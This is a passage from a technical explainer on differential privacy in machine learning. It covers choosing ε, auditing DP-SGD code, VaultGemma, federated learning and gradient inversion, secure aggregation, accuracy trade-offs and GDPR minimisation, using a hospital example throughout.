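The protection a given ε provides also depends on the type of attack. McKenna and colleagues note that ε = 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, but that other researchers have found even larger values effective against reconstruction. Rebuilding a whole record takes much more information than determining whether it was in the training data.

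The extra protection at a large ε has been measured in experiments and can disappear. It may depend on what attackers don't know, so it could fail against a former employee who has a copy of the hospital's files. *Stolen Memories* (2019) tested an attack on models trained with differential privacy at several values of ε, and concludes that the practical benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted".

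In the 2023 draft of their NIST guidelines, *SP 800-226*, Near and colleagues reported a consensus that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many deployed systems used values up to 20, and they warned that the larger values do not always provide meaningful privacy. NIST published the final version, with more precise wording, in March 2025.

### Who and what the guarantee covers

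In the draft, Near and colleagues arranged the parts of a guarantee as a pyramid, with ε at the top. Lower layers include the unit of privacy, the correctness of the algorithms, and the security of the stored data. If one of these fails, even a very small ε gives little protection. For instance, the hospital still holds all 10,000 records, and they warned that a breach of the raw data would "completely nullify" the guarantee.

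The definition of differential privacy compares two datasets that differ by one unit of data. This unit of privacy may be a single event, a document or everything about a person. Near and colleagues considered it more important in many ways than ε. Their example is a café that sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. If the unit is a single purchase, differential privacy hides whether that customer bought 610 or 611 lattes, but not whether he bought a handful or several hundred.

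To protect all of a person's records together, an organisation can limit how many each person contributes. A hospital that keeps at most three admissions per patient needs enough noise to hide three records, and far more if it keeps up to 20. Here, removing records contributes to a formal guarantee because the hospital matches the noise to the per-patient limit.

Text is harder to divide into units. A patient's illness may appear in her own messages, her sister's emails and a colleague's notes, so a guarantee for each document, or even for each author, doesn't cover everything written about her. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, cites research that found that neither differential privacy nor removing sensitive text fully meets the expectations of the people who wrote the training data. The line between public and private text is also blurred, and whether repeating information violates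 someone's privacy depends largely on where it reappears.

### Auditing the code

A privacy proof applies only if the code follows it. A programmer might clip the average gradient of a batch instead of each patient's gradient, which lets one patient have too much influence. Rounding can also leak information, because some noisy results may be possible only if a particular record is in the data. In their draft, Near and colleagues compared the difficulty of writing such code to that of writing cryptographic code and recommended using existing software libraries.

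An audit attacks the training code to check its claimed ε. The auditor trains many models with a chosen record and many without it, then measures how well an attack tells them apart. Rearranging the first limit on attacks gives

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ)/false-positive rate).

Suppose the hospital's software is said to guarantee ε = 1. An auditor trains 1,000 models with a patient's record and 1,000 without it, and the attack flags 300 of the first group and 10 of the second. The formula gives an ε of at least ln(30), or 3.4. The gap is too large to be due to chance, so the claim is false. Debenedetti and colleagues used this kind of test to show that filtering out duplicates had broken the guarantee of DP-SGD.

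The number of models limits what an audit can detect. Even if the attack made no mistakes on any of the 2,000 models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, so the auditor could prove only that ε is at least about 5.8. The audit therefore could not disprove a claim of ε = 8, even if the real value were 50.

Tests on a single finished model have a similar problem. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, consider a test that wrongly flags one record in 1,000. Among 1,000 training records, it will flag about one by chance even if the model leaks nothing, so a few extra flags would not stand out. The test could therefore miss a leak that affects several people in every 1,000, which could mean dozens of patients in the hospital's data.

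Brännvall and colleagues argue that organisations should validate such tests the way laboratories validate measuring instruments, by trying each test on cases with a known answer and reporting the smallest leak it can detect. The hospital could do this by deliberately training a model that leaks data about a few invented patients, then checking whether its test detects the leak.

### Language models trained with differential privacy

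In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, then the largest openly available language model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the model, which has one billion parameters. The model performs similarly to non-private models from about five years earlier.

Training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 passages of text in each batch. The noise added to each parameter had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the clipping limit, which averaging over the batch reduced to about a millionth of the limit. Across a billion parameters, the averaged noise had a total length of about 4% of the limit. With the same noise and only 1,000 passages per batch, that length would be about 19 times the limit, and the noise would drown out what the model was supposed to learn.

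Sinha and colleagues also tested whether the model had memorised its training text. They gave it 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from each of about a million samples of that text and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or near-exact matches, whereas every non-private Gemma model they compared had memorised a detectable amount. The test measures only one kind of leak, but the result is consistent with the privacy guarantee.

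VaultGemma's unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which is shorter than many articles. The training program sometimes split a document across several sequences, and could include the same document up to seven times. The guarantee applies to each copy separately. For a text that appears in seven sequences, ε = 2 and the published δ imply only ε = 14 and a δ of about 0.00002. Someone whose address appears on hundreds of web pages gets no useful guarantee from the published figures.

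The small unit also helps explain how Google could train such a large model at ε = 2. McKenna and colleagues trained seven sizes of an older type of language model, with up to 778 million parameters, at many levels of noise to work out how best to use a given amount of data, computing power and ε. They found that the best model size is much smaller when training is private. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy.

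When a developer trains a model on one sequence from each of 100 million people with ε = 1, using more than about 10²⁰ operations brings little or no benefit unless the developer also gets more data or accepts a larger ε. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally at ε ≈ 10 would require data from about a billion people. Google had no such dataset of individual contributors, but its 13 trillion tokens make about 13 billion sequences.

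Some developers use DP-SGD only when adapting an existing model to new data. If a hospital uses it to adapt a public language model to its doctors' notes, the privacy guarantee covers the notes. Sinha and colleagues warn that it doesn't cover the text the original model was trained on, which may include personal information from the web.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that private models, including VaultGemma, state more false facts, which is a risk for medical use. They adapted a six-billion-parameter model to about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, then asked it to write about AI topics that were new to it. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of its claims were correct, compared with 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model, which had never seen the articles, scored 32.9%.

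A differentially private model is meant to learn little from any single passage, and Ramesh and colleagues found that such a model learns a fact only if the fact recurs several times. When the models failed to learn a fact, they generated something false in its place, which would be dangerous in a summary of a patient's treatment.

### What federated learning sends

Federated learning avoids storing raw data centrally, a risk that DP-SGD does not address. Suppose three hospitals want to train a shared disease model without pooling their records. A server sends each hospital the current model. Each hospital computes an update from its own patients' records and returns it, and the server averages the updates and sends out the improved model. Phones can take part in the same way, often running several training steps on their own data before returning an update.

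Someone who breaks into the server finds no patient records there. But the updates are computed from those records and can reveal them. The simplest case is a logistic regression that gives each of the 20 attributes a weight, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability p of disease. For one patient with attributes x and diagnosis y, where 1 means ill and 0 means healthy, the gradient is

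(p − y) × x for the weights, and p − y for the constant.

The server can recover all 20 of the patient's attributes by dividing the number for each attribute by the number for the constant, which is p − y. If p is 0.3 and she has the disease (y = 1), the number for the constant is −0.7. If the number for a blood test is −0.56, her result was −0.56 / −0.7 = 0.8. The server also learns her diagnosis, because p lies between 0 and 1, so p − y is negative only if she has the disease.

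In a larger network, or with several patients in a batch, the attacker has to search for records that match the gradient. Researchers at MIT showed how in 2019. In this attack, called gradient inversion, the attacker starts with invented records, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts the records until their gradient matches the real one as closely as possible. Amazon's *Preserving the privacy of AI training data* describes a test on images of handwritten letters in which the attack recovered a single image exactly, and three images from a batch of seven.

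These are small batches of very simple images. The search becomes harder when a hospital computes its update from thousands of patients, or a phone takes several training steps before sending its update, because the update then mixes much more information together. The test therefore shows that updates can expose raw data, but does not show that a server could routinely recover it from a large federated system.

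An attacker who can change the model can recover records more directly by adding a layer whose first neuron responds to every record in the batch, the second to all but one, the third to all but two, and so on. For example, if the batch contains patients aged 40, 55 and 70, the neurons could respond to ages above 30, 50 and 60. The first neuron's gradient then combines all three patients, and the second's combines the two older ones. The attacker subtracts the second gradient from the first to isolate the 40-year-old's contribution, then recovers her record by division, as in the logistic regression.

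### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the sum of the updates, and secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that provides it without revealing any single update. For example, if three hospitals hold the numbers 5, 2 and 4, the server receives only their sum, 11. In a simple version, each hospital splits its number into random parts that add up to it, keeps one part and sends one to each of the other hospitals.

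| | Part for hospital 1 | Part for hospital 2 | Part for hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 (holds 5) | 9 | −7 | 3 |
| Hospital 2 (holds 2) | −4 | 8 | −2 |
| Hospital 3 (holds 4) | 1 | 6 | −3 |
| Sum | 6 | 7 | −2 |

Each hospital adds up the parts it has and announces only the result. The three results add up to 11, the correct total. Hospital 1 has seen −4 from hospital 2 and 1 from hospital 3, but these are random numbers, so it learns nothing from them about those hospitals' actual values, 2 and 4. A real update contains one such value for every parameter in the model.

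When Amazon's researchers tried the gradient inversion attack again on an update protected in this way, the attack recovered no images. But the total is exact and can still leak information. If hospitals 1 and 2 work together, they can subtract their own updates from the total to get hospital 3's. This is harder with thousands of phones, because nearly all of them would have to cooperate.

The attack with the added layer also works on the combined gradient, because it separates records after they have been combined. In Amazon's test, a dishonest participant used it to recover all but one of the images in the other participants' batches.

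### Why the final model still needs differential privacy

The finished model can reveal who was in the training data even if every participant is honest and nobody sees an individual update. Hospitals that combine their gradients at every step get essentially the same model as if they had pooled their records, so membership inference works equally well on it. Federated learning and secure aggregation hide the records during training, but they don't limit what the final model reveals, so neither provides an ε for it.

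Adding noise to the combined gradient, as in DP-SGD, provides that limit. In Amazon's test, the attack with the added layer recovered nothing meaningful once the combined gradient was differentially private with ε = 1.5.

If the server adds the noise, the participants have to trust it with the exact total. They can avoid this by each adding a small share of the noise before secure aggregation. The variances of independent noise add up, so if 100 hospitals each add noise with a tenth of the required standard deviation, the total has the required amount. The server then sees only the noisy sum. A hospital that colludes with the server can subtract its own share, so the hospitals need to add some extra noise.

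Federated learning can make it easier to protect a whole person. If each phone belongs to one person and clips its entire update, the guarantee covers everything the phone contributed. With only three hospitals, hiding a whole hospital's contribution would take so much noise that the model would learn almost nothing, so each hospital has to clip its gradients patient by patient instead.

Amazon reports that its fraud prevention teams train models with differential privacy on customers' financial data. It doesn't state the ε or the unit of privacy for those models, so its customers can't work out how much protection they have.

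## What each method costs in accuracy for the protection it gives

A disease model usually makes more mistakes if the hospital trains it on fewer patients or adds noise during training. *From Differential Privacy to Bounds on Membership Inference* (Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) gives the best argument that a model can lose less accuracy from using fewer patients. In tests on three image collections, training on a smaller random sample could limit membership inference with less loss of accuracy than using a stricter ε. All the models used differential privacy, so the smaller sample supplemented it rather than replacing it.

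### A limit on the attacker's precision

The argument is about an attack's precision, the share of the people it labels as members who really are. Suppose the hospital trains on each patient's record independently with probability p and keeps the selection secret. Before an attacker sees the model, the odds that a given patient is in the training data are p/(1 − p).

If training satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, seeing the model can multiply these odds by at most e^ε, as with any other private output. The attacker's uncertainty about the rest of the sample doesn't change this, because every training set that includes her has a counterpart that differs only in leaving her out, and the limit holds for each such pair:

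odds afterwards ≤ e^ε × p/(1 − p).

Written as a probability, this becomes

precision ≤ 1/(1 + e^−ε × (1 − p)/p).

| Highest possible precision | p = 50% | p = 10% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| ε = 2 | 88% | 45% | 6.9% |
| ε = 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 97% |
| No differential privacy | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At ε = 2, at most 88% of an attacker's claims that a patient was in the training data can be correct when half the patients are used for training. Training on a tenth of the patients lowers that limit to 45%. No ε could lower it that far with half the patients, because an attacker who names every patient is right half the time.

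A smaller sample also lets the hospital raise ε. Sampling 10% of the records instead of 50% divides the starting odds by nine, so ε can rise by ln 9, or about 2.2, without changing the limit on precision. A larger ε means less noise, which may improve the model more than having fewer records harms it.

*Bounding Membership Inference* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, tests this trade. It fixes the limit on precision at the level that half the data gives with ε = 1, 2 or 3, then tries other sampling rates, each with the largest ε that the limit allows. On CIFAR-10, the highest accuracy reached during training tended to come from 30% of the images, while accuracy at the end of training was often best with 10%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 50% was often best. Less data can therefore help accuracy, but the best amount depends on the task.

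### What happens to the patients in the sample

The smaller sample makes the attacker's first guess worse, but it doesn't reduce e^ε, the factor by which the model can improve that guess. If the hospital uses the smaller sample to justify a larger ε, the patients in the sample lose protection. The table compares two options for the 10,000 patients, both with the same limit on precision. It assumes an attack as strong as the guarantee allows, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

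| | Half the patients, ε = 1 | A tenth of the patients, ε = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the training data | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Highest true-positive rate | 0.27% | 2.4% |
| Patients correctly identified | 14 | 24 |
| Patients wrongly accused | 5 | 9 |
| Precision | 73% | 73% |

A match is equally reliable in both cases, but a patient in the smaller training set is nine times as likely to be correctly identified. Precision is a reasonable measure for an attacker deciding how far to trust a match, but a patient who knows that the hospital used her record would care more about the true-positive rate, which is the chance that the attack identifies her.

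Thudi and colleagues also ran the LiRA attack on models trained with DP-SGD. They compared its precision with the precision of always guessing "member", and found that the attack gained most at medium sampling rates and less at low ones. They conclude that low sampling rates weaken the attack disproportionately, but a model that leaked the same amount at every sampling rate would also produce this pattern. If access to the model always tripled the attacker's odds of being right, precision would rise by 15 points at a sampling rate of 10% (from 10% to 25%), by 25 points at 50% (from 50% to 75%), and by 6 points at 90% (from 90% to 96%).

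The limit on precision, like privacy amplification, requires the hospital to keep the sample secret. The limit also requires the hospital to draw each patient independently. Families are easier to detect than individuals. At ε = 2 and p = 10%, the limit is 45% for a claim that the hospital used one particular patient, but 83% for a claim that it used at least one of three siblings.

The limit on precision doesn't hold exactly for DP-SGD because its δ is above zero. Thudi and colleagues give an example with ε = 1 in which an attacker who waits for a sufficiently extreme result can be almost certain that a record was used. But even 95% certainty would require noise about 12 standard deviations from its average, which will never happen in practice. The limit still holds almost unchanged for any attack that finds a reasonable share of members. With δ = 10⁻⁵ and an attack that finds at least 10%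 of members, the correction is about one part in 10,000.

The 2024 abstract limits the claim to membership inference and states that the bounds "do not replace DP". This is because e^ε has no upper limit without differential privacy, as the last row of the first table shows, so a small sample alone does not guarantee any limit on how precise an attack on the model can be.

### Why differential privacy needs more data

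Clipping and noise both make DP-SGD less accurate. Clipping shrinks the largest gradients, which often come from records the model still gets wrong. The noise reduces accuracy less when the hospital can average it over more records.

Suppose the hospital counts the cases in its records, with ε = 0.1, to estimate how common the disease will be among future patients. If 5% of its patients have the disease, the typical errors are as follows.

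| Records used | Error from having a limited sample | Error from privacy noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.22 percentage points | 0.14 percentage points |
| 2,000 | 0.49 percentage points | 0.71 percentage points |

Using a fifth of the records roughly doubles the sampling error but makes the privacy error five times as large. The privacy error is smaller than the sampling error with 10,000 records but larger with 2,000.

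A hospital that uses differential privacy therefore has a reason to collect more records, which conflicts with data minimisation. If it discards records before private training, the model has less information to learn from, and the added noise has a larger effect on what remains. Public data can ease this conflict. A model that first learns general skills from data that needs no protection needs to learn less from the private records.

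### Current gaps in accuracy

Results on photographs of everyday objects overstate how well private training can work for a hospital. The standard DP-SGD result for CIFAR-10 without public data, from 2022, is 56.4% accuracy at ε = 1 and 81.4% at ε = 8, compared with over 95% without privacy. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) still uses it as the benchmark. Accuracy at ε = 1 rises to 94.7% if the model first trains on public photographs, but these closely resemble the private ones.

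*Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this progress carries over to medicine, using 224,316 chest X-rays and a retinal scan dataset with 35,126 training images. The table gives the AUC, which here measures how well a model tells diagnoses apart, so higher is better.

| Images and model | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
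|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, no public data | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| X-rays, trained first on public photographs | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Retinal scans, no public data | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Retinal scans, trained first on public photographs | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The model in the first row uses simple, fixed image features, which suit private training and limit what it can learn without privacy, so it loses only three points at ε = 1. A hospital free to use any method would instead compare the private models with the best published results without privacy, which are 0.94 for the X-rays and 0.95 for the retinal scans. For the X-rays, the best private results listed are 0.86 at ε = 1 and 0.89 at ε = 8, losses of eight and five points.

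Public photographs helped less on the medical images than on CIFAR-10. One large public model, with no training on the medical images, did no better than chance on the retinal scans. Several techniques that had raised private accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not consistently help on the medical images. Mokhtari and colleagues left out most public collections of retinal scans because they did not expect differential privacy to work well on fewer than 100 images.

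The ε values in these tests apply to each image rather than each patient. The X-ray collection has about 3.5 images per patient, so a hospital that wanted ε = 1 for each patient would need more noise and lose more accuracy.

Text models can lose even more accuracy. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a Llama model with about a billion parameters sorted news stories by topic with 90% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning and 77% after private fine-tuning at ε = 8. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy fell from 80% to 48%, where guessing would give about 33%. Strengthening the guarantee from ε = 8 to ε = 3 lowered accuracy by only about two more points on each task.

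### Comparisons at equal accuracy

Many informal defences are said to reduce leakage without such losses. Aerni and colleagues showed that earlier evaluations had understated the leakage of five of these defences. They also checked whether the five offered a better trade-off between accuracy and privacy than DP-SGD. None of the original evaluations had included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the defences had been compared with private models that few people would want to use.

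The researchers tuned each defence to leak as little as possible while keeping at least 88% accuracy, then tuned two DP-SGD models to reach 88% and 91%. They trained 64 models per defence, because measuring every image's exposure separately would have taken thousands. Their attacks targeted 500 test images designed to be as exposed as the most vulnerable real ones, and each model was trained on a random half of them.

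One defence trains a model on the real photographs, uses it to generate artificial images, and trains a second model only on those. It appeared to be one of the most private defences when results were averaged over ordinary images. But when the test images had wrong labels, the attack identified 72% of the ones that were in the training data, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The wrong labels had passed into the second model even though it never processed a real photograph.

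Another defence, SELENA, is closer to training on a subset. It trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model to label each image using only the outputs of models that were not trained on that image. The attack found 14% of mislabelled images, but 53% when each had a near-copy that was in the training data half the time. A model trained on the mislabelled image tends to give the near-copy the same wrong label, and SELENA can still use that model to label the near-copy. Leaving a record out therefore does not protect it if the final model can learn about it from a similar record.

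Among models with similar accuracy, those trained with DP-SGD leaked the least. The best informal defence exposed ten times as many of the test images as the DP-SGD model with 88% accuracy. Informal defences with accuracy similar to the 91% DP-SGD model exposed at least 5.5 times as many as that model did.

These two DP-SGD models have ε above 3,000 and above 100 million, so their formal guarantees are worthless. At this accuracy, DP-SGD is itself an informal defence, although clipping and a little noise still limit how much one unusual image can affect the model. The evidence comes from one image collection and from attacks on the finished model, and a better attack might find more leakage.

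Aerni and colleagues did not test training on a random subset, but their results can be roughly compared with the accuracy figures for random subsets in the survey by Moser and colleagues. The networks differ, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Random subset, no privacy | DP-SGD without public data |
|---|---|---|
| About 75% | 10% of the images | ε between 4 and 6 |
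| About 88% | 20% of the images | ε above 3,000 |
| About 91% | 30% of the images | ε above 100 million |

At 75% accuracy, training on a subset protects the 90% of images left out but guarantees nothing for the rest. DP-SGD at ε = 4 covers every image: at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can detect that a given image was used in training more than about 5.5% of the time. At 88% accuracy, DP-SGD no longer gives a useful guarantee, while training on a subset still leaves out 80% of the images. A hospital that needs high accuracy and has no public data to build on can therefore guarantee protection for the patients it leaves out, but has only the results of privacy tests for those it trains on.

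### Later tests of the defences

*DIME* (2026) offers some support for DP-SGD in a different kind of model, an image generator trained on 1,000 photographs of faces. Without DP-SGD, five attacks found between 10% and 22% of the training images at a false-positive rate of 1%. With it, none found more than 1.8%, whether ε was 1, 4 or 10. The paper's claim that DP-SGD is a complete defence goes too far, because the test kept the length of training equal but not the quality of the generated faces. A model trained privately on only 1,000 images may have learned little that could leak.

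*Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) instead finds that the best compromise between privacy, accuracy and computing time comes from regularisation and dropout, two common ways to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. But the paper leaves true-positive rates at low false-positive rates for future work, so its ranking could hide the exposure of a few people, as the averages in the original defence evaluations did.

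The same paper suggests protecting the most vulnerable records specifically. That would reduce accuracy less than adding noise for everyone, but the hospital would first have to identify those records. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that the set of most vulnerable records changes from one training run to the next. Of the 500 most vulnerable images in a run, an average of 330 were also in the top 500 in another run. Only 134 images were in the top 500 in all 12 runs.

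Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that, even in the stricter measurements, a false-positive rate calculated over many people can differ from the rates for individuals. In a group of 1,000 patients, a rate of 0.1% could mean that an attack wrongly identifies ten of them as part of the training data 10% of the time and never makes that mistake with the others. Aerni and colleagues' scores also combine results from 500 test images, so they may have the same problem. Jälkö and colleagues propose a correction that, in its simplest form, needs no extra computation.

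### Rare cases lose the most

DP-SGD also failed to protect the most exposed images when Aerni and colleagues raised its accuracy to about 92%. They suspect that no defence could do better without public data, because a theorem by Feldman shows that when data contains many rare cases, the most accurate possible model has to memorise some of them.

If only one of the hospital's patients has a certain form of the disease, the model has to learn from that single record to recognise the next such patient, and an attacker may then be able to detect the record. Differential privacy prevents this by design. At μ = 1, one record can shift the training result by no more than about the size of the noise, so the model can't reliably learn anything that only one patient's record shows.

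Differential privacy adds noise that can hide the effect of one patient with a rare form of a disease, but 20 patients with the same form can together shift the result by up to 20 times as much as one. If the hospital first reduces its data to a random 20%, only about four of them remain, and their combined effect is at most about four times the noise. Without differential privacy, the model could still memorise those four patients' records, which would preserve some accuracy for future patients but put the four patients' privacy at risk. Using both methods together makes it hardest to serve people with rare conditions.

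In *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, Parsarad and Wagner (2025) observed similarly uneven losses in recommendations of films and local businesses. They tested four types of recommender with DP-SGD and with local differential privacy, which adds noise to each user's data before training, much like the coin-toss survey. A neural network trained with DP-SGD did best, losing less than 10% of its recommendation quality at ε ≈ 1. Two simpler models lost more, especially for users with niche tastes. A fourth type, which learns to rebuild each user's history from a compressed version, became much worse for groups with little data.

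DP-SGD generally narrowed the gap between how often the systems recommended popular and less popular items, while local differential privacy mostly left it unchanged. Noise can narrow this gap by making recommendations less personal, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean fairer recommendations. Parsarad and Wagner conclude that neither method is better overall.

Minimisation seems to reduce recommenders' accuracy less than differential privacy does. Leysen and colleagues could remove a third or more of users' histories with a 2% loss of quality, but the remaining histories had no formal protection. Parsarad and Wagner also cite research that found shorter histories can make a recommender easier to manipulate with fake data.

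### Choosing the best records privately

*Data Efficient Subset Training with Differential Privacy* describes an attempt to choose the most useful training records under differential privacy, using GLISTER. This would help if private training needs good data and minimisation allows only a little. As an earlier section reported, however, the private choice was nearly random and gave worse models than a truly random subset, because the method has to make so many choices.

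Ordinary GLISTER adds records to the subset one by one, each time looking for the one with the highest score. The private version makes each choice with the exponential mechanism, which picks at random but favours records with high scores. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1 and one patient's record can change them by up to 1. With ε₁ for a single choice, the probability of picking a record is then proportional to

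exp(ε₁ × score/2).

If the hospital chooses only one record, with ε₁ = 1, the best record is 1.65 times as likely to be chosen as the worst. If it chooses 2,000 records with a total ε of 1, simple addition allows each choice only ε₁ = 0.0005. The best record is then only 1.00025 times as likely to be chosen as the worst. The better bound that allows a small δ raises this ratio to about 1.002, but the hospital would still use up its ε on a practically random draw.

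Private GLISTER was also the slowest method to reach its final accuracy in the tests, which used total ε values of 3 and 8. Every method used the same training settings, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

The one exception was datasets where some categories were much rarer than others, on which private GLISTER did better than both the random subset and the full data. A hospital with few cases of a disease has this kind of data, so the method may be worth testing there.

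In the main tests, private training on all the data gave the best models, whereas Thudi and colleagues found that a smaller sample can improve accuracy. The results differ because the two experiments held different things constant. The GLISTER researchers gave every method the same ε, so a smaller subset meant less data with no reduction in noise to make up for it. Thudi and colleagues held the attacker's precision constant and let ε rise as the sample shrank. Their smaller samples gave better models because the patients in them had a weaker guarantee.

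## Combining the methods, and what data protection law asks of each

The hospital needs different defences against a thief who copies its database and a stranger who queries its disease model. In their 2025 survey, Staab and colleagues sort methods by the point at which training data leaks. It can leak during collection, after the hospital has prepared it for training, from storage, or through the finished model. The table applies their analysis to the hospital and shows what each method protects on its own.

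| Method | During collection | After preparation | From storage | Through the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a subset of records | Nothing | Left-out patients | Left-out patients, if the hospital deletes their records | Left-out patients |
| Removing attributes | Nothing, unless the hospital never asks for them | Removed values | Removed values, if the hospital deletes the originals | Removed values |
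| Central differential privacy | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Everyone, with a guarantee |
| Local differential privacy | Everyone, with a guarantee | Everyone, with a guarantee | Everyone, with a guarantee | Everyone, with a guarantee |
| Federated learning | Raw data, but updates can leak it | Needs secure aggregation as well | Raw data, but updates can leak it | Needs differential privacy as well |

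The entries for left-out patients and removed values assume that nobody can infer them from what remains.

A thief who copies the database gets all 10,000 records whether the hospital trained its model at ε = 10 or ε = 0.01. If the hospital deletes 8,000 of them, the thief gets 2,000, each still with all 20 attributes. Combining deletion with differentially private training protects the remaining 2,000 patients against people who use the model, but not against the thief.

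Local differential privacy protects at every point because patients add the noise before they hand over their data, but it makes the results far less accurate. In the coin-toss survey, where ε is about 1.1, the hospital's estimate of how many of its 10,000 patients have the disease would typically be off by 87. If the hospital collected honest answers and added noise only to the total, the published figure would be off by about one at the same ε.

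Staab and colleagues also list two points at which a new patient's data can leak when the hospital uses the model. If the model runs on a cloud provider's computers, the provider sees everything the hospital sends about the new patient. Central differential privacy and federated learning don't prevent this, because they protect only the people in the training data. Removing attributes helps, because a model with eight inputs needs only eight values from each new patient. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, could hide even those eight. It can also hide training data, though so far only for simple models. But a model trained on encrypted records is ideally identical to one trained on the raw records, so it leaks just as much.

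### Combinations that help and combinations that conflict

Dropping irrelevant attributes makes private training more accurate. Suppose only five of the 20 attributes help to predict the disease, and the model is a logistic regression with one weight per attribute and a constant. DP-SGD then adds noise to 21 numbers at every step, and the noise in the 15 useless weights makes predictions worse. The useless attributes also add to the length of each patient's gradient, which DP-SGD clips to a fixed limit. If all 21 numbers in a gradient are about the same size, the six useful ones (five weights and the constant) account for only √(6/21), or 53%, of its length. Without the useless attributes they account for all of it, so the useful part of a clipped gradient is nearly twice as large, while the noise on each number stays the same.

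Dropping records has the opposite effect. Staab and colleagues note that the two kinds of protection conflict, because the extra records that private training needs also give a database thief more to steal. Cutting the dataset before producing synthetic data can increase the risk, because a generator trained on few records is more likely to memorise them.

The most serious conflict arises when the hospital uses patients' records to decide what to train on and leaves that step out of its privacy calculation. Suppose it includes a certain drug as an attribute only if at least 50 patients with the disease take it. Ann has the disease and takes the drug, and so do 49 others, so the model has an input for the drug only if her record is included. Someone who knows the other 9,999 records can tell from the model's list of inputs that Ann is in the data and has the disease. The probability of that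 list is 1 with her record and 0 without it, so the whole process has no differential privacy guarantee with δ below 1, even if the hospital then trains at ε = 1.

The hospital can leave out everyone under 18 without weakening the trained model's privacy guarantee, because the rule applies to each patient separately. Adding or removing one record before the filter therefore changes at most one record after it. Tossing a coin to decide whether to include each patient is safe for the same reason. But if a rule compares or counts patients, one changed record before the filter can change many after it, as happened when a filter for duplicates broke the guarantee of DP-SGD.

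The hospital can safely choose attributes using published medical studies, without using any of its ε. It can also choose them from its own records with a differentially private procedure, as long as it adds the ε for that choice to the ε for training, for example 0.2 for the choice and 0.8 for training. Researchers have repaired rules for choosing public training data in a similar way.

### A pipeline for the hospital

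One sound way to combine the methods is as follows:

1. The hospital writes down its purpose, which is to predict the disease in new patients. It uses published studies to pick eight of the 20 attributes and replaces exact ages with five-year bands. It copies only these values into a research database, which cuts 200,000 values to 80,000 without leaving out a patient.
2. It merges each patient's admissions into one record, so that the guarantee covers a person and not a single visit.
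3. It sets ε = 1 and δ = one in a million before training, and uses an accountant to calculate the noise.
4. It trains with DP-SGD on all 10,000 records. If it compares several models on patients' data and keeps the best, it counts that choice towards ε too.
5. It audits the training software with invented patients and attacks the model on behalf of its most unusual real ones.
6. It releases the model and deletes the research database. It still needs the original files to treat patients, so it has to protect those with access controls and encryption.
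7. When doctors use the model, they enter only the eight attributes.

If several hospitals want to train a model together, they can replace the shared research database with federated learning and secure aggregation, and each hospital adds its share of the noise. The other steps stay the same.

The order matters most for the first step, because if the hospital picked the eight attributes by testing all 20 on its own patients, it would have to count that test's privacy loss toward its ε. The model can still be too inaccurate, especially for rare forms of the disease, and the hospital may then have to choose between a weaker privacy guarantee and a less useful model.

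### Minimisation is a duty even with differential privacy

The GDPR's minimisation rule applies to all personal data the hospital processes, including data it uses for private training. A hospital that records every patient's religion for a disease model that doesn't need it breaks the rule, even if it trains at ε = 0.1. Staab and colleagues point out that differential privacy reduces the personal information in a model only at a late stage, and so meets the legal requirement only in part.

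The rule may still allow the extra records that private training needs, because it requires data to be adequate for the purpose as well as limited to what is necessary. If a model trained at ε = 1 is useless with 2,000 patients but works well with 10,000, the hospital can reasonably argue that it needs all 10,000. It should support this with accuracy figures for several dataset sizes. The argument doesn't extend to irrelevant attributes, which make private training worse.

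### When data counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, but a minimised dataset isn't necessarily anonymous. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published a draft test in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. Under this test, data is anonymous if it doesn't relate to a person, or if nobody relevant can identify that person by means they are reasonably likely to use. A person can be identified even without a name, if they can be distinguished from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. The chance of identification must be insignificant, though it need not be zero.

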